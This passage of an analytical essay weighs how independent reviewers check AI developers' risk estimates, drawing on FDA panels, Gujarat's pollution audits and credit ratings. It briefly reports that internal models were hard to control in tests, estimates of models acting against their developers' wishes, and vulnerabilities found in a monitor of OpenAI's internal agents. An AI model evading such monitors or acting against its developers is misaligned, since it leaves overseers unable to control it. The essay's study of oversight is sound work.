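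Formal committees can be one-sided too. In July 2026, the FDA asked an advisory committee whether specialised pharmacies should be allowed to make drugs from several *peptides*, short chains of amino acids popular with wellness influencers. The FDA had restricted some of them three years earlier over safety concerns (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*), but Kennedy wanted to make them easier to get. The panel included experts who promote peptides, according to ABC News' *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (2026), and FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before it met.

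The committee backed the first two peptides by eight votes to six with one abstention, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. FDA staff had advised against this, and Semuels (2026), in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*, calls rejecting that advice highly unusual. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so the choice of one panelist could have mattered. By the end of the two-day meeting, the committee had narrowly backed six peptides, though the FDA does not have to follow its advice.

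Excluding shareholders in peptide companies would not have been enough to balance that panel. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter written for the FDA in the 1990s, distinguishes financial conflicts from "intellectual bias", where a member is already too convinced of a position. An official who knows the experts' public views can choose members with that bias who have no financial ties.

The FDA's regular committees are still operating. One met in July to vote on treatments for a muscle-wasting disease and for skin cancer, and on September 30, 2026, the FDA announced a nationwide search for new members. But the agency's leadership is unsettled. Gardner (2026) reports in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term.

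### What carries over to AI

Pham-Kanter's results suggest asking whether a reviewer has any ties and whether those ties are only to the developer under review. AI evaluators' own independence rules rely mainly on disclosure and do not make that distinction. But ties to several AI companies may not balance each other as well as ties to rival drug makers seem to, because a harsh verdict on one drug can help a competing drug, whereas a strict standard for catastrophic risk could delay every developer's next model.

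Ties also matter more on a small panel. Suppose one member has an 83% chance of voting in the maker's favour, the rate found among people who served only on the maker's boards, and every other member is equally likely to vote either way. The chance of a favourable majority then rises from 50% to 58% on a panel of 13, and to 67% on a panel of three. AI risk reports usually have only a few outside reviewers, so there is more reason to exclude people with strong ties from an AI panel than from an FDA committee.

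The FDA's advisers have support that reviewers of AI models lack. Before selling a drug, a company must show that it works and is safe enough, and FDA scientists analyse the trial data themselves, so the committee can compare the company's account with the agency's. If a side effect appears later, the FDA can have the drug taken off the market, as it did with Bextra. Withdrawal would help little if an AI model's first serious failure was a catastrophe, and a panel that depended on the developer's own analysis would have no independent account to compare it with.

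Registration would transfer more easily. Before running each safety test, a developer could register it with an outside body, state what result would count as dangerous, and later disclose the result or explain why it was missing. Anthropic stopped setting its tests in advance because they changed too often, but a register would only need an entry shortly before each test, so the methods could keep changing. The body could keep the details secret until release. Readers would know if a developer had run five tests and reported only the most reassuring one. The register would work less well for informal experiments, which researchers run constantly and could use to find out the likely answer before registering a test.

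An AI panel would also need protection from whoever appoints it. If a single official could replace every member at once, as Kennedy did, the panel would be only as independent as that official. Congress could divide the appointments among several institutions, stagger the members' terms and allow removal only for misconduct. It could also let existing members stay until a court settled any dispute over their replacements, so that a lawsuit did not leave models without a reviewer.

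## What outside reviewers of AI risk reports have found

Researchers could count thousands of bond defaults and FDA votes, but there are only a handful of cases in which outsiders have seen much of an AI developer's private evidence and then published their own view of its risk estimate. The most detailed cases involve METR and Anthropic. They concern one danger, which is that AI takes over the work of AI research and each model helps build a more powerful successor faster than people can make it safe.

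### The February report

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research at "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed with that rating, but concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was not enough to establish it.

Anthropic's models had already reached top scores on most of its tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer rule much out, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one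 who put it at 45%, so even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not show that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not answered directly.

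METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured the five worried employees, though it read only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic asked only those five to reconsider, and nobody checked whether any of the eleven reassuring answers also rested on a misunderstanding. The wording also favored reassuring answers, because the key question was in a table about capabilities that Anthropic did not expect to see.

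Some of the survey's errors could have made the model look more dangerous than it was, for example if employees overestimated how much it helped them. METR doubts that people can judge this accurately, partly because of its own 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation, but AI could still speed up progress enormously by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it.

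### What Anthropic supplied, and what the review changed

METR began its official review on March 6, when Anthropic gave it a document with the survey questions, details of the follow-up conversations, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for faster progress. Anthropic later added an analysis of how staff used the model, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes. METR could also draw on an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. For that review, Anthropic had shared five passages missing from the report's public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

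METR counted this as meaningful evidence that the risk was lower, but not enough. It was persuaded by its own tests, which suggested that the model could not automate research, and by months of public use without any credible report that the model had done so. As far as METR could tell, Anthropic's estimate was right, but Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model.

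On April 27, METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review, an original that assessed the report as it stood and an updated version that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It had done the same for the sabotage report in March (METR, 2026). In the updated version, METR dropped one significant criticism, about the miscounted survey answer, and one minor one. It no longer objected to how Anthropic had presented its evidence, but it still judged the evidence inadequate. METR recommended that readers use the original version.

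Seven weeks of review therefore made the account of the survey more accurate but did not change the grade, and the model was already on sale. By then Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither version covered.

METR had suggested that Anthropic report measures that give earlier warning, such as how quickly its algorithms were becoming more efficient. By August, Anthropic's private report contained leading indicators from which an outsider could calculate a rate of progress. METR's suggestion may not have prompted this, since Anthropic was already monitoring for acceleration in February.

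### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, a 186-page document published on August 14, raised two of the company's own risk estimates, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The estimate for models acting against their developers' wishes went from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also raised its estimate for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing that its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that it failed to notice for eleven months. A developer can evidently raise an estimate when it finds bad news, but for those eleven months Anthropic's lower estimate was based on protection that was partly missing.

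The grade for automated research stayed at "low", but with less conviction than before. In the public version of its report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

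Both descriptions of 1.97 are accurate, but a reader of the public version would not have known that the company was within 2% of the threshold on one of its own measures, or that the company considered it plausible that it was over the threshold.

In a note dated July 8, a week before Anthropic took stock of its models for the report, METR had already argued from public data that the boost to Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than twofold. It based this on an eightfold rise in the amount of code contributors were merging into the company's codebase. A boost to individual researchers does not translate directly into faster progress for the company, so the note could not settle the matter, but Anthropic had at least one higher outside estimate available before it published its own.

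In its November review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same threshold appears to decide whether a heavily redacted report must go to an outside reviewer, so an estimate just under two also kept the review optional. METR's review took place because Anthropic arranged it. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have demanded a review but had not.

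In this case the company invited a reviewer anyway, so the estimate did not protect it from criticism. But another company could have used the same estimate to avoid outside review. The voluntary reviews also took longer than the 30 days the policy sets for compulsory ones. METR published its views on two sections of the report nearly ten and twelve weeks after it came out.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

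Alongside that review, METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. It interviewed staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that this was more than METR had expected to see, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

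Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup had been 1.3 times or three times instead.

The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa describe how METR tried several ways of interpreting it.

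| What METR measured | Pace since October 2025, compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to treat task difficulty. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so someone could have defended a figure well below two or one above it, whichever they wanted.

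Adding Anthropic's latest internal models changed the estimate, which had been about 1.7 without them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. An outsider without access to the internal models would have had only this more reassuring data.

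METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

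These figures do not show that Anthropic's August statement was false. METR's twofold estimate is for October, three months after the date the Risk Report covered. The two figures also measure different things. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, and Anthropic could truthfully write that AI had not doubled the pace.

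They also do not prove that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. METR compared the new pace with the average over about a year and a half, but the policy also requires the new pace to be double the fastest pace the company had sustained without much help from AI. METR noted that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its best earlier pace was 20% above the average, double the average would be only 1.67 times the best. The choice of baseline could therefore determine whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic had defined the baseline.

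METR's staff drew conclusions of different strength. Those who reviewed the August report called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' assessment that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. If Anthropic had quoted only one of these opinions, its choice would have affected how likely readers thought it was that the threshold had been crossed.

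Outsiders had sometimes given lower estimates than the company. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In September, Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. METR raised its estimate after it saw the company's data. Without that data, a panel of independent experts might well have estimated a smaller speed-up, and a lower risk, than Anthropic did.

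### What Anthropic redacted

Before METR published its assessment, Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did not want to help other developers move faster.

This concern is reasonable both for a company that believes AI is advancing too fast and for one that wants to stay ahead of its rivals. Both motives would lead to the same redactions, so readers cannot tell which one was behind any particular redaction. METR wrote that it had to rely on the company's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

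Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the evidence it could not publish makes a stronger case for acceleration than the evidence it did publish. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Anthropic also narrowed the review partway through by dropping a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached any conclusion, so the decision is not evidence of a bad result. But outsiders still cannot check whether the company devotes as much computing power to safety as they might expect, and they know about the cancellation only because METR was free to mention it.

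METR's terms varied from one project to another, which makes it hard to judge a review without reading its small print.

| METR's work in 2026 | What it saw | Anthropic's control over publication | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | Supplementary documents and correspondence | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
| October review of the August report's section on misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Redaction and a general veto | Nothing |
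| November assessment of acceleration | Internal data, documents and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The veto in the October review is surprising because METR had written in the spring that it wanted to move away from general vetoes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had engaged them before it announced better terms for evaluators. They made small changes after feedback from the company but kept all their conclusions.

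A company's power to block publication can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who knows about the power may soften criticism in advance. If a company did block a review, the public might never find out. For the February report, Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made a veto easier to notice.

The table also shows that METR had less secret material to write about in the first two reviews, so their lack of redactions is not a sign of greater openness. The more a company shows a reviewer, the more it may want to remove, which makes counting redactions a poor way to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had few important redactions. It states that no company withheld anything important to the report's conclusions except where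 the text says so.

### The company's answer, and a committee's request

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, are the two people who approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, and both are co-founders of the company.

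On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. She called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

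Byrne replied the same day. In his letter, also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case against publishing the material, but argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic has called the findings serious and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, so without the full assessment the committee has to rely heavily on METR's judgment. That is a reason to share it, even if Anthropic could answer that politicians leak and that a dozen other parliaments might ask next.

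It is hard to tell how much METR's work affected Anthropic's own estimate. On November 10, five days after METR published, the company told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. METR may have prompted the change, or both organizations may have been responding to the same internal data. Amodei had called on companies to slow down as early as September, before METR finished its work.

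### OpenAI's disputed threshold

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, objected to OpenAI's recent release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. The programming model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cyberattacks under its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required extra safeguards against such a model acting outside its developers' control, and OpenAI released it without them. If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53 by not following its own framework.

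OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the extra safeguards to apply only when a model combined high cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

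The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not be sure of that, because an earlier and weaker model had already done very well at long autonomous tasks. It also thought that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

Unlike METR, the Midas Project worked from public documents, so it could test OpenAI's reasoning but not its evidence. The dispute shows that one internal finding can affect whether a developer applies a safeguard. OpenAI accepted that the model was dangerous in one respect, but decided that it didn't need a safeguard because of its judgment about the model's autonomy and its reading of its own rule. The complaint came days after the release, and only California's attorney general can enforce the law.

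Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected the working system, though METR has not verified this. Vulnerabilities like these are easier to act on than a disagreement over whether a risk is "low", because reviewers and the developer can both see them and the developer can fix them.

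### When the outside evidence agrees

OpenAI has also chosen an alarming estimate itself, giving GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra a cyber rating of "Critical". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supported that rating on December 1, 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

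The institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The tests therefore measured what the models can do, which is what the rating describes, rather than how likely a criminal is to get that help from the commercial version.

The public already had access to both models when the institute published. A "Critical" rating did not prevent their release, so the decision must have depended on the estimate of how well the safeguards worked. A developer can be frank about a model's abilities without jeopardizing its release if the developer also decides whether the safeguards are good enough. An outside check of the estimate of a model's abilities is therefore of limited use unless someone outside also checks the estimate of its safeguards.

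### Disagreement among staff

Employees see evidence that no reviewer has seen, and some disagree with their companies before a release. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

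Most employees own shares that would lose value if their company stopped releasing models, so their warnings go against their financial interest and deserve extra weight. It is less clear how many hold this view, because "many" could mean fifty people or a thousand, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter.

Neither company had published a risk estimate for these models, so there was nothing to compare with the employees' view. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Six days later, the British MP David Reed asked the government about a decision by Anthropic to pause the release of its next model. The foreign office minister Chris Elmore neither confirmed nor denied that Anthropic had made this decision (*USA*,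 Reed and Elmore, 2026). If Anthropic did pause, this would be the clearest case of a worrying estimate changing a release, and the estimate would have come from inside the company.

Reviewers could learn a lot from employees like these, but an employee who talks to a reviewer without permission can be fired. OpenAI dismissed three researchers accused of sharing information with METR. A company has a legitimate reason to punish leaks, and it might give reviewers less access if it could not control what its staff told them. But other employees may conclude that it is safer not to contact a reviewer at all, even about a danger that management has played down.

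### What a few permitted reviews can establish

The main cases compare as follows.

| Case | Company's estimate | Other estimate | Timing of the other estimate | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report | Very low risk | METR: very low, but the report's evidence was inadequate | After release | METR expected a correction to the survey summary |
| Anthropic's August report | Low risk; speed-up below two | METR: low risk; threshold plausibly crossed | After release | Anthropic told investors five days later that it had met the threshold |
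| GPT-5.3-Codex | No long-range autonomy | Midas Project: OpenAI could not rule it out | After release | OpenAI defended its reading of the framework |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | "Critical" cyber capability | UK AI Security Institute: supports the rating | After release | The rating stood |
| Strongest internal models | None published | Many staff: not safe to release | Before release | Both companies said they might slow down |

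METR agreed with Anthropic's overall grade for automated research both times. Defenders of letting developers choose their own risk estimates can fairly cite this, since METR saw private evidence and has shown that it is willing to criticise. But two agreements are weak evidence about developers in general. Even if reviewers would reject the overall grade in 78% of all risk reports, they would accept it in both of two randomly chosen reports about one time in 20. Both of these reports also came from one company, which had invited the reviewer, so they are not a random sample. A developer with worse evidence has more reason not to invite a reviewer.

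METR and Anthropic could both call a risk "low" and still differ by a factor of ten, because neither gave a probability. They did differ when they discussed more specific claims. METR thought Anthropic's summary of its survey and its public wording about the speed-up were both more reassuring than the evidence allowed. One would expect this from a company whose interests colour its judgment, but also from a reviewer whose job is to look for overconfidence and who has less reason to report that a company was too gloomy.

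The reviews are better evidence about particular documents than about how biased developers' estimates are in general. They show that a major developer published a grade without adequate support, and that it expressed less confidence in its private text than in its public one. No outsider could have found that difference without access to the private text. Whether developers usually understate their risks, and by how much, depends on all their reports, including those that no reviewer has seen. To answer that, someone other than the developers would have to choose which reports are reviewed.

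## Whether taking the choice away works: assigned auditors and stalled reforms

The Indian state of Gujarat has tried assigning auditors to companies instead of letting the companies choose them. The auditors measured factory pollution, which someone else could measure again a few days later. Researchers could therefore tell whether assigned auditors were more truthful or just harsher.

### How Gujarat's plants bought their audits

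In 1996, Gujarat's High Court ordered the state's more polluting industrial plants to submit a yearly audit to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year and sample its waste water and chimney gases. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

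These safeguards did little. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

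### The experiment

The four economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial, starting in 2009, at all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They left 240 plants to hire their own auditors and randomly chose the other 233 for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
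- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

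Late in the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the plants that hired their own auditors, without telling the auditors in advance. The table shows the results for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases).

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Plants that hired their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
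| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

The hired auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings as over the limit, while 59% of the repeat readings were over it. When dozens of auditors' readings cluster just below a limit and the repeat readings don't, the most likely explanation is that auditors made numbers up. A single figure just under a threshold, such as the 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's data, proves nothing on its own.

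Across all pollutants, 29% of hired auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced that share by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants with assigned auditors polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the trial, reports this as a 28% fall. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme 1% of readings nearly halves it.

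The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where the excess was less than half the limit. More truthful reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

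### Why assignment cannot take all the credit

The researchers introduced assignment, central payment and rechecking together because they had too few plants to test each separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. An assigned auditor who was paid too little might still skip the measurements. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep a higher fee and invent the readings. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business, even with some rechecking.

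Two findings suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy helped, but the trial does not show how much assignment would achieve alone. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants with assigned auditors rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently rechecked also reported more accurately at plants that had hired them. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise who got a bonus or when.

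The trial also began in a market where fabrication was common, so it is weaker evidence about evaluators such as METR, which do the work and believe their own conclusions. Assignment by a board will not make an honest but optimistic evaluator less optimistic, but it would prevent the developer from choosing evaluators for their optimism.

### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012 but needed the High Court's consent, which took until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that four years later officials were still only reading the reports,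 and nobody was repeating measurements on site. 3ie, which had funded the trial, suggested that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain this. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but made no changes.

Gujarat adopted the parts of the package that are hardest to evaluate separately and left out the rechecks, so the 80% improvement may not apply to the scheme it now runs. India's national auditor, the CAG, later looked at reports on 26 plants from 2017 to 2019. According to *Other important issues*, a chapter of the CAG's 2022 audit, only six of the reports included a calculation of the plant's total air emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections, and the public could not see the reports.

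Many of these plants were much larger than those in the trial. The errors show that auditors can do poor work even when the plant did not choose them, but not that the auditors were favouring the plants. The regulator was also less able to catch mistakes, because the state had abolished 223 of its posts in 2018.

India has since adopted random assignment nationally. Rules issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) give government-assigned auditors the right to enter a site, take samples and see relevant documents. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and still mention audits that a company assigns itself. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticises the rules for weak transparency and for leaving it unclear who has authority over what.

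### The Franken amendment

The United States came close to assigning credit raters. On May 13, 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat. It would have required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to set up a board to choose which agency gave each new structured security its first rating. Eleven Republicans supported the amendment, according to ProPublica's *Senate Vote 146*.

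Rooney (2010) reported in *Senate moves to curb ratings agency conflicts* that investors would have held most of the board's seats. Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board* notes that issuers could not have asked for a particular agency, and that the board would have had to consider assigning agencies by lottery or rota. The board could also have used a partly random formula that took past performance into account, according to MinnPost (2010). Issuers could still have bought additional ratings from agencies they chose, but investors would have had at least one rating from an agency the issuer had not chosen.

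Christopher Dodd, the Democratic senator in charge of the wider financial reform bill, opposed the amendment. He said the idea had merit but needed more study in case it had unintended consequences, according to a news report quoted by Daily Kos. When negotiators from the House and Senate combined their bills, they replaced the board with a study.

Section 939F of the resulting Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC two years to report. Chapman's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* explains that the SEC then had to create an assignment system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better. This default was weaker than it looked because Congress set no deadline for the decision and let the SEC judge what rules were necessary.

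The SEC reported in December 2012, five months late. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, the report's three options were to assign raters, change how agencies were paid, or improve an existing programme meant to help agencies rate securities when the issuer had not hired them. The SEC chose none of these and recommended a roundtable, which took place in May 2013. No assignment system followed. Kane (2020), who led the SEC's credit ratings office, described in a speech a registration system that favoured no particular business model.

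### Europe's rotation rule

The European Union required some issuers to change rating agencies. In 2011, the European Commission proposed this for most issuers that pay for their own ratings, but the regulation adopted in 2013 applied it only to *re-securitisations*, which are securities built from other structured securities. An agency could rate new deals backed by the same company's assets for four years, and then had to stop for up to four years. The rule did not apply to small agencies, and it stopped applying if at least four agencies each rated more than a tenth of the market.

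In 2019, the EU banned most new re-securitisations, so the rule applied to few new deals. It would have been a weak test of independent selection anyway, because the issuer still chose the next agency. Gujarat had a similar three-year limit before the trial, but auditors still needed to attract new clients when they left old ones, and the limit did not stop them from inventing readings.

The 2013 regulation also required issuers of structured securities to get ratings from two agencies, but issuers chose both agencies, so the rule had the same weakness as the double AAA ratings on American CDOs.

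### Whether the objections were sound

PolicyRisk lists several possible problems with assignment that Congress asked the SEC to study. One was that investors might treat an officially assigned rating as a government guarantee and do less checking themselves. This worry was reasonable, but regulators had already encouraged the same reliance by using ratings to decide which bonds many funds could hold.

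Another problem was how to set fees. Gujarat could use a flat fee because nine in ten of the plants were textile factories, whereas some CDOs take far more work to rate than others. A board could have based fees on complexity, so this was a reason to design the system carefully rather than abandon it.

The hardest problem was how to reward good raters. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have little reason to improve, which is true under a simple lottery. A board could give more work to the agencies with the best records, but it would need years of default data to identify them, because AAA-rated securities rarely default in normal times, and when they do, many tend to default together.

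These objections justified starting with a trial. The SEC could have assigned raters to a random sample of new securities and compared the results with ordinary ratings, but it never did. If a law let an AI regulator decide later whether to assign evaluators, assignment could stall in the same way, particularly if the companies objected. A law could avoid this by starting assignment on a fixed date unless Congress voted to stop it.

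### Two assigned evaluators for a new model

In an AI version, a developer could tell a public board that it plans to release a model. The board would then draw two evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones, excluding anyone with a disqualifying tie to the developer. Both would have a legal right to see whatever the developer's own safety staff can see. They would work separately, and each would submit an estimate before seeing the other's or the developer's. If the two estimates fell on opposite sides of the risk limit, the board would draw a third evaluator and the majority would decide.

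A levy on developers' revenue pays for the work. At 0.1%, it would have raised almost $17 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. The levy should not be charged per release, because evaluators would then collectively earn less if their findings led developers to release fewer models.

The table applies this scheme to the dangerous model from the earlier examples, whose true risk is 0.5% against a limit of 0.1%.

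| How the evaluators are chosen | Chance that the dangerous model passes |
|---|---|
| Developer hires the one known for the lowest estimates | 55% |
| Board assigns one at random | 24% |
| Board assigns two, plus a third if they disagree | 15% |
| Same, if shared mistakes cause half the variance | 21% |

Most of the gain comes from taking the choice away from the developer. Extra evaluators help less, especially if they all rely on the same tests or assumptions. If their estimates were independent, the board would need a third evaluator 37% of the time. It could instead require both of the first two evaluators to pass the model, which would cut the dangerous model's chance of passing to 6%. But that rule would also block a safe model (true risk 0.02%) 43% of the time, compared with 15% under the majority rule.

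### Small pools, secrets and delay

Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while far fewer organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model. With a small pool, a developer could influence the draw by creating conflicts of interest. If the board draws two evaluators at random from a pool of six, two of them lenient, the chance of drawing both lenient ones is 7%. If the developer invests in two of the strict ones, so that the board has to exclude them, the chance rises to 17%. The law would therefore have to stop developers from investing in organisations on the list, and limit when they could hire those organisations' staff.

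Evaluators who moved between rival companies could also carry secrets with them. The board could make them work on the developer's premises and bar individuals from assessing a competitor for a year, but this would shrink the pool of evaluators further. If the developer keeps the right to redact, it can still hide the evidence behind an unwelcome estimate. The board could instead decide what to redact and always publish the estimates, even when it withholds some of the evidence.

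Evaluators would also have little time, since an investigation as long as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic could outlast the gap between models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An AI board could assign two evaluators to each developer, each for two years, and replace one every year so that the other always knew the company's systems. The evaluators might grow friendlier towards the company over two years, but it would have no say over their next assignment. The time allowed for their estimates should start only once they have full access, or a developer could use it up by handing over data slowly.

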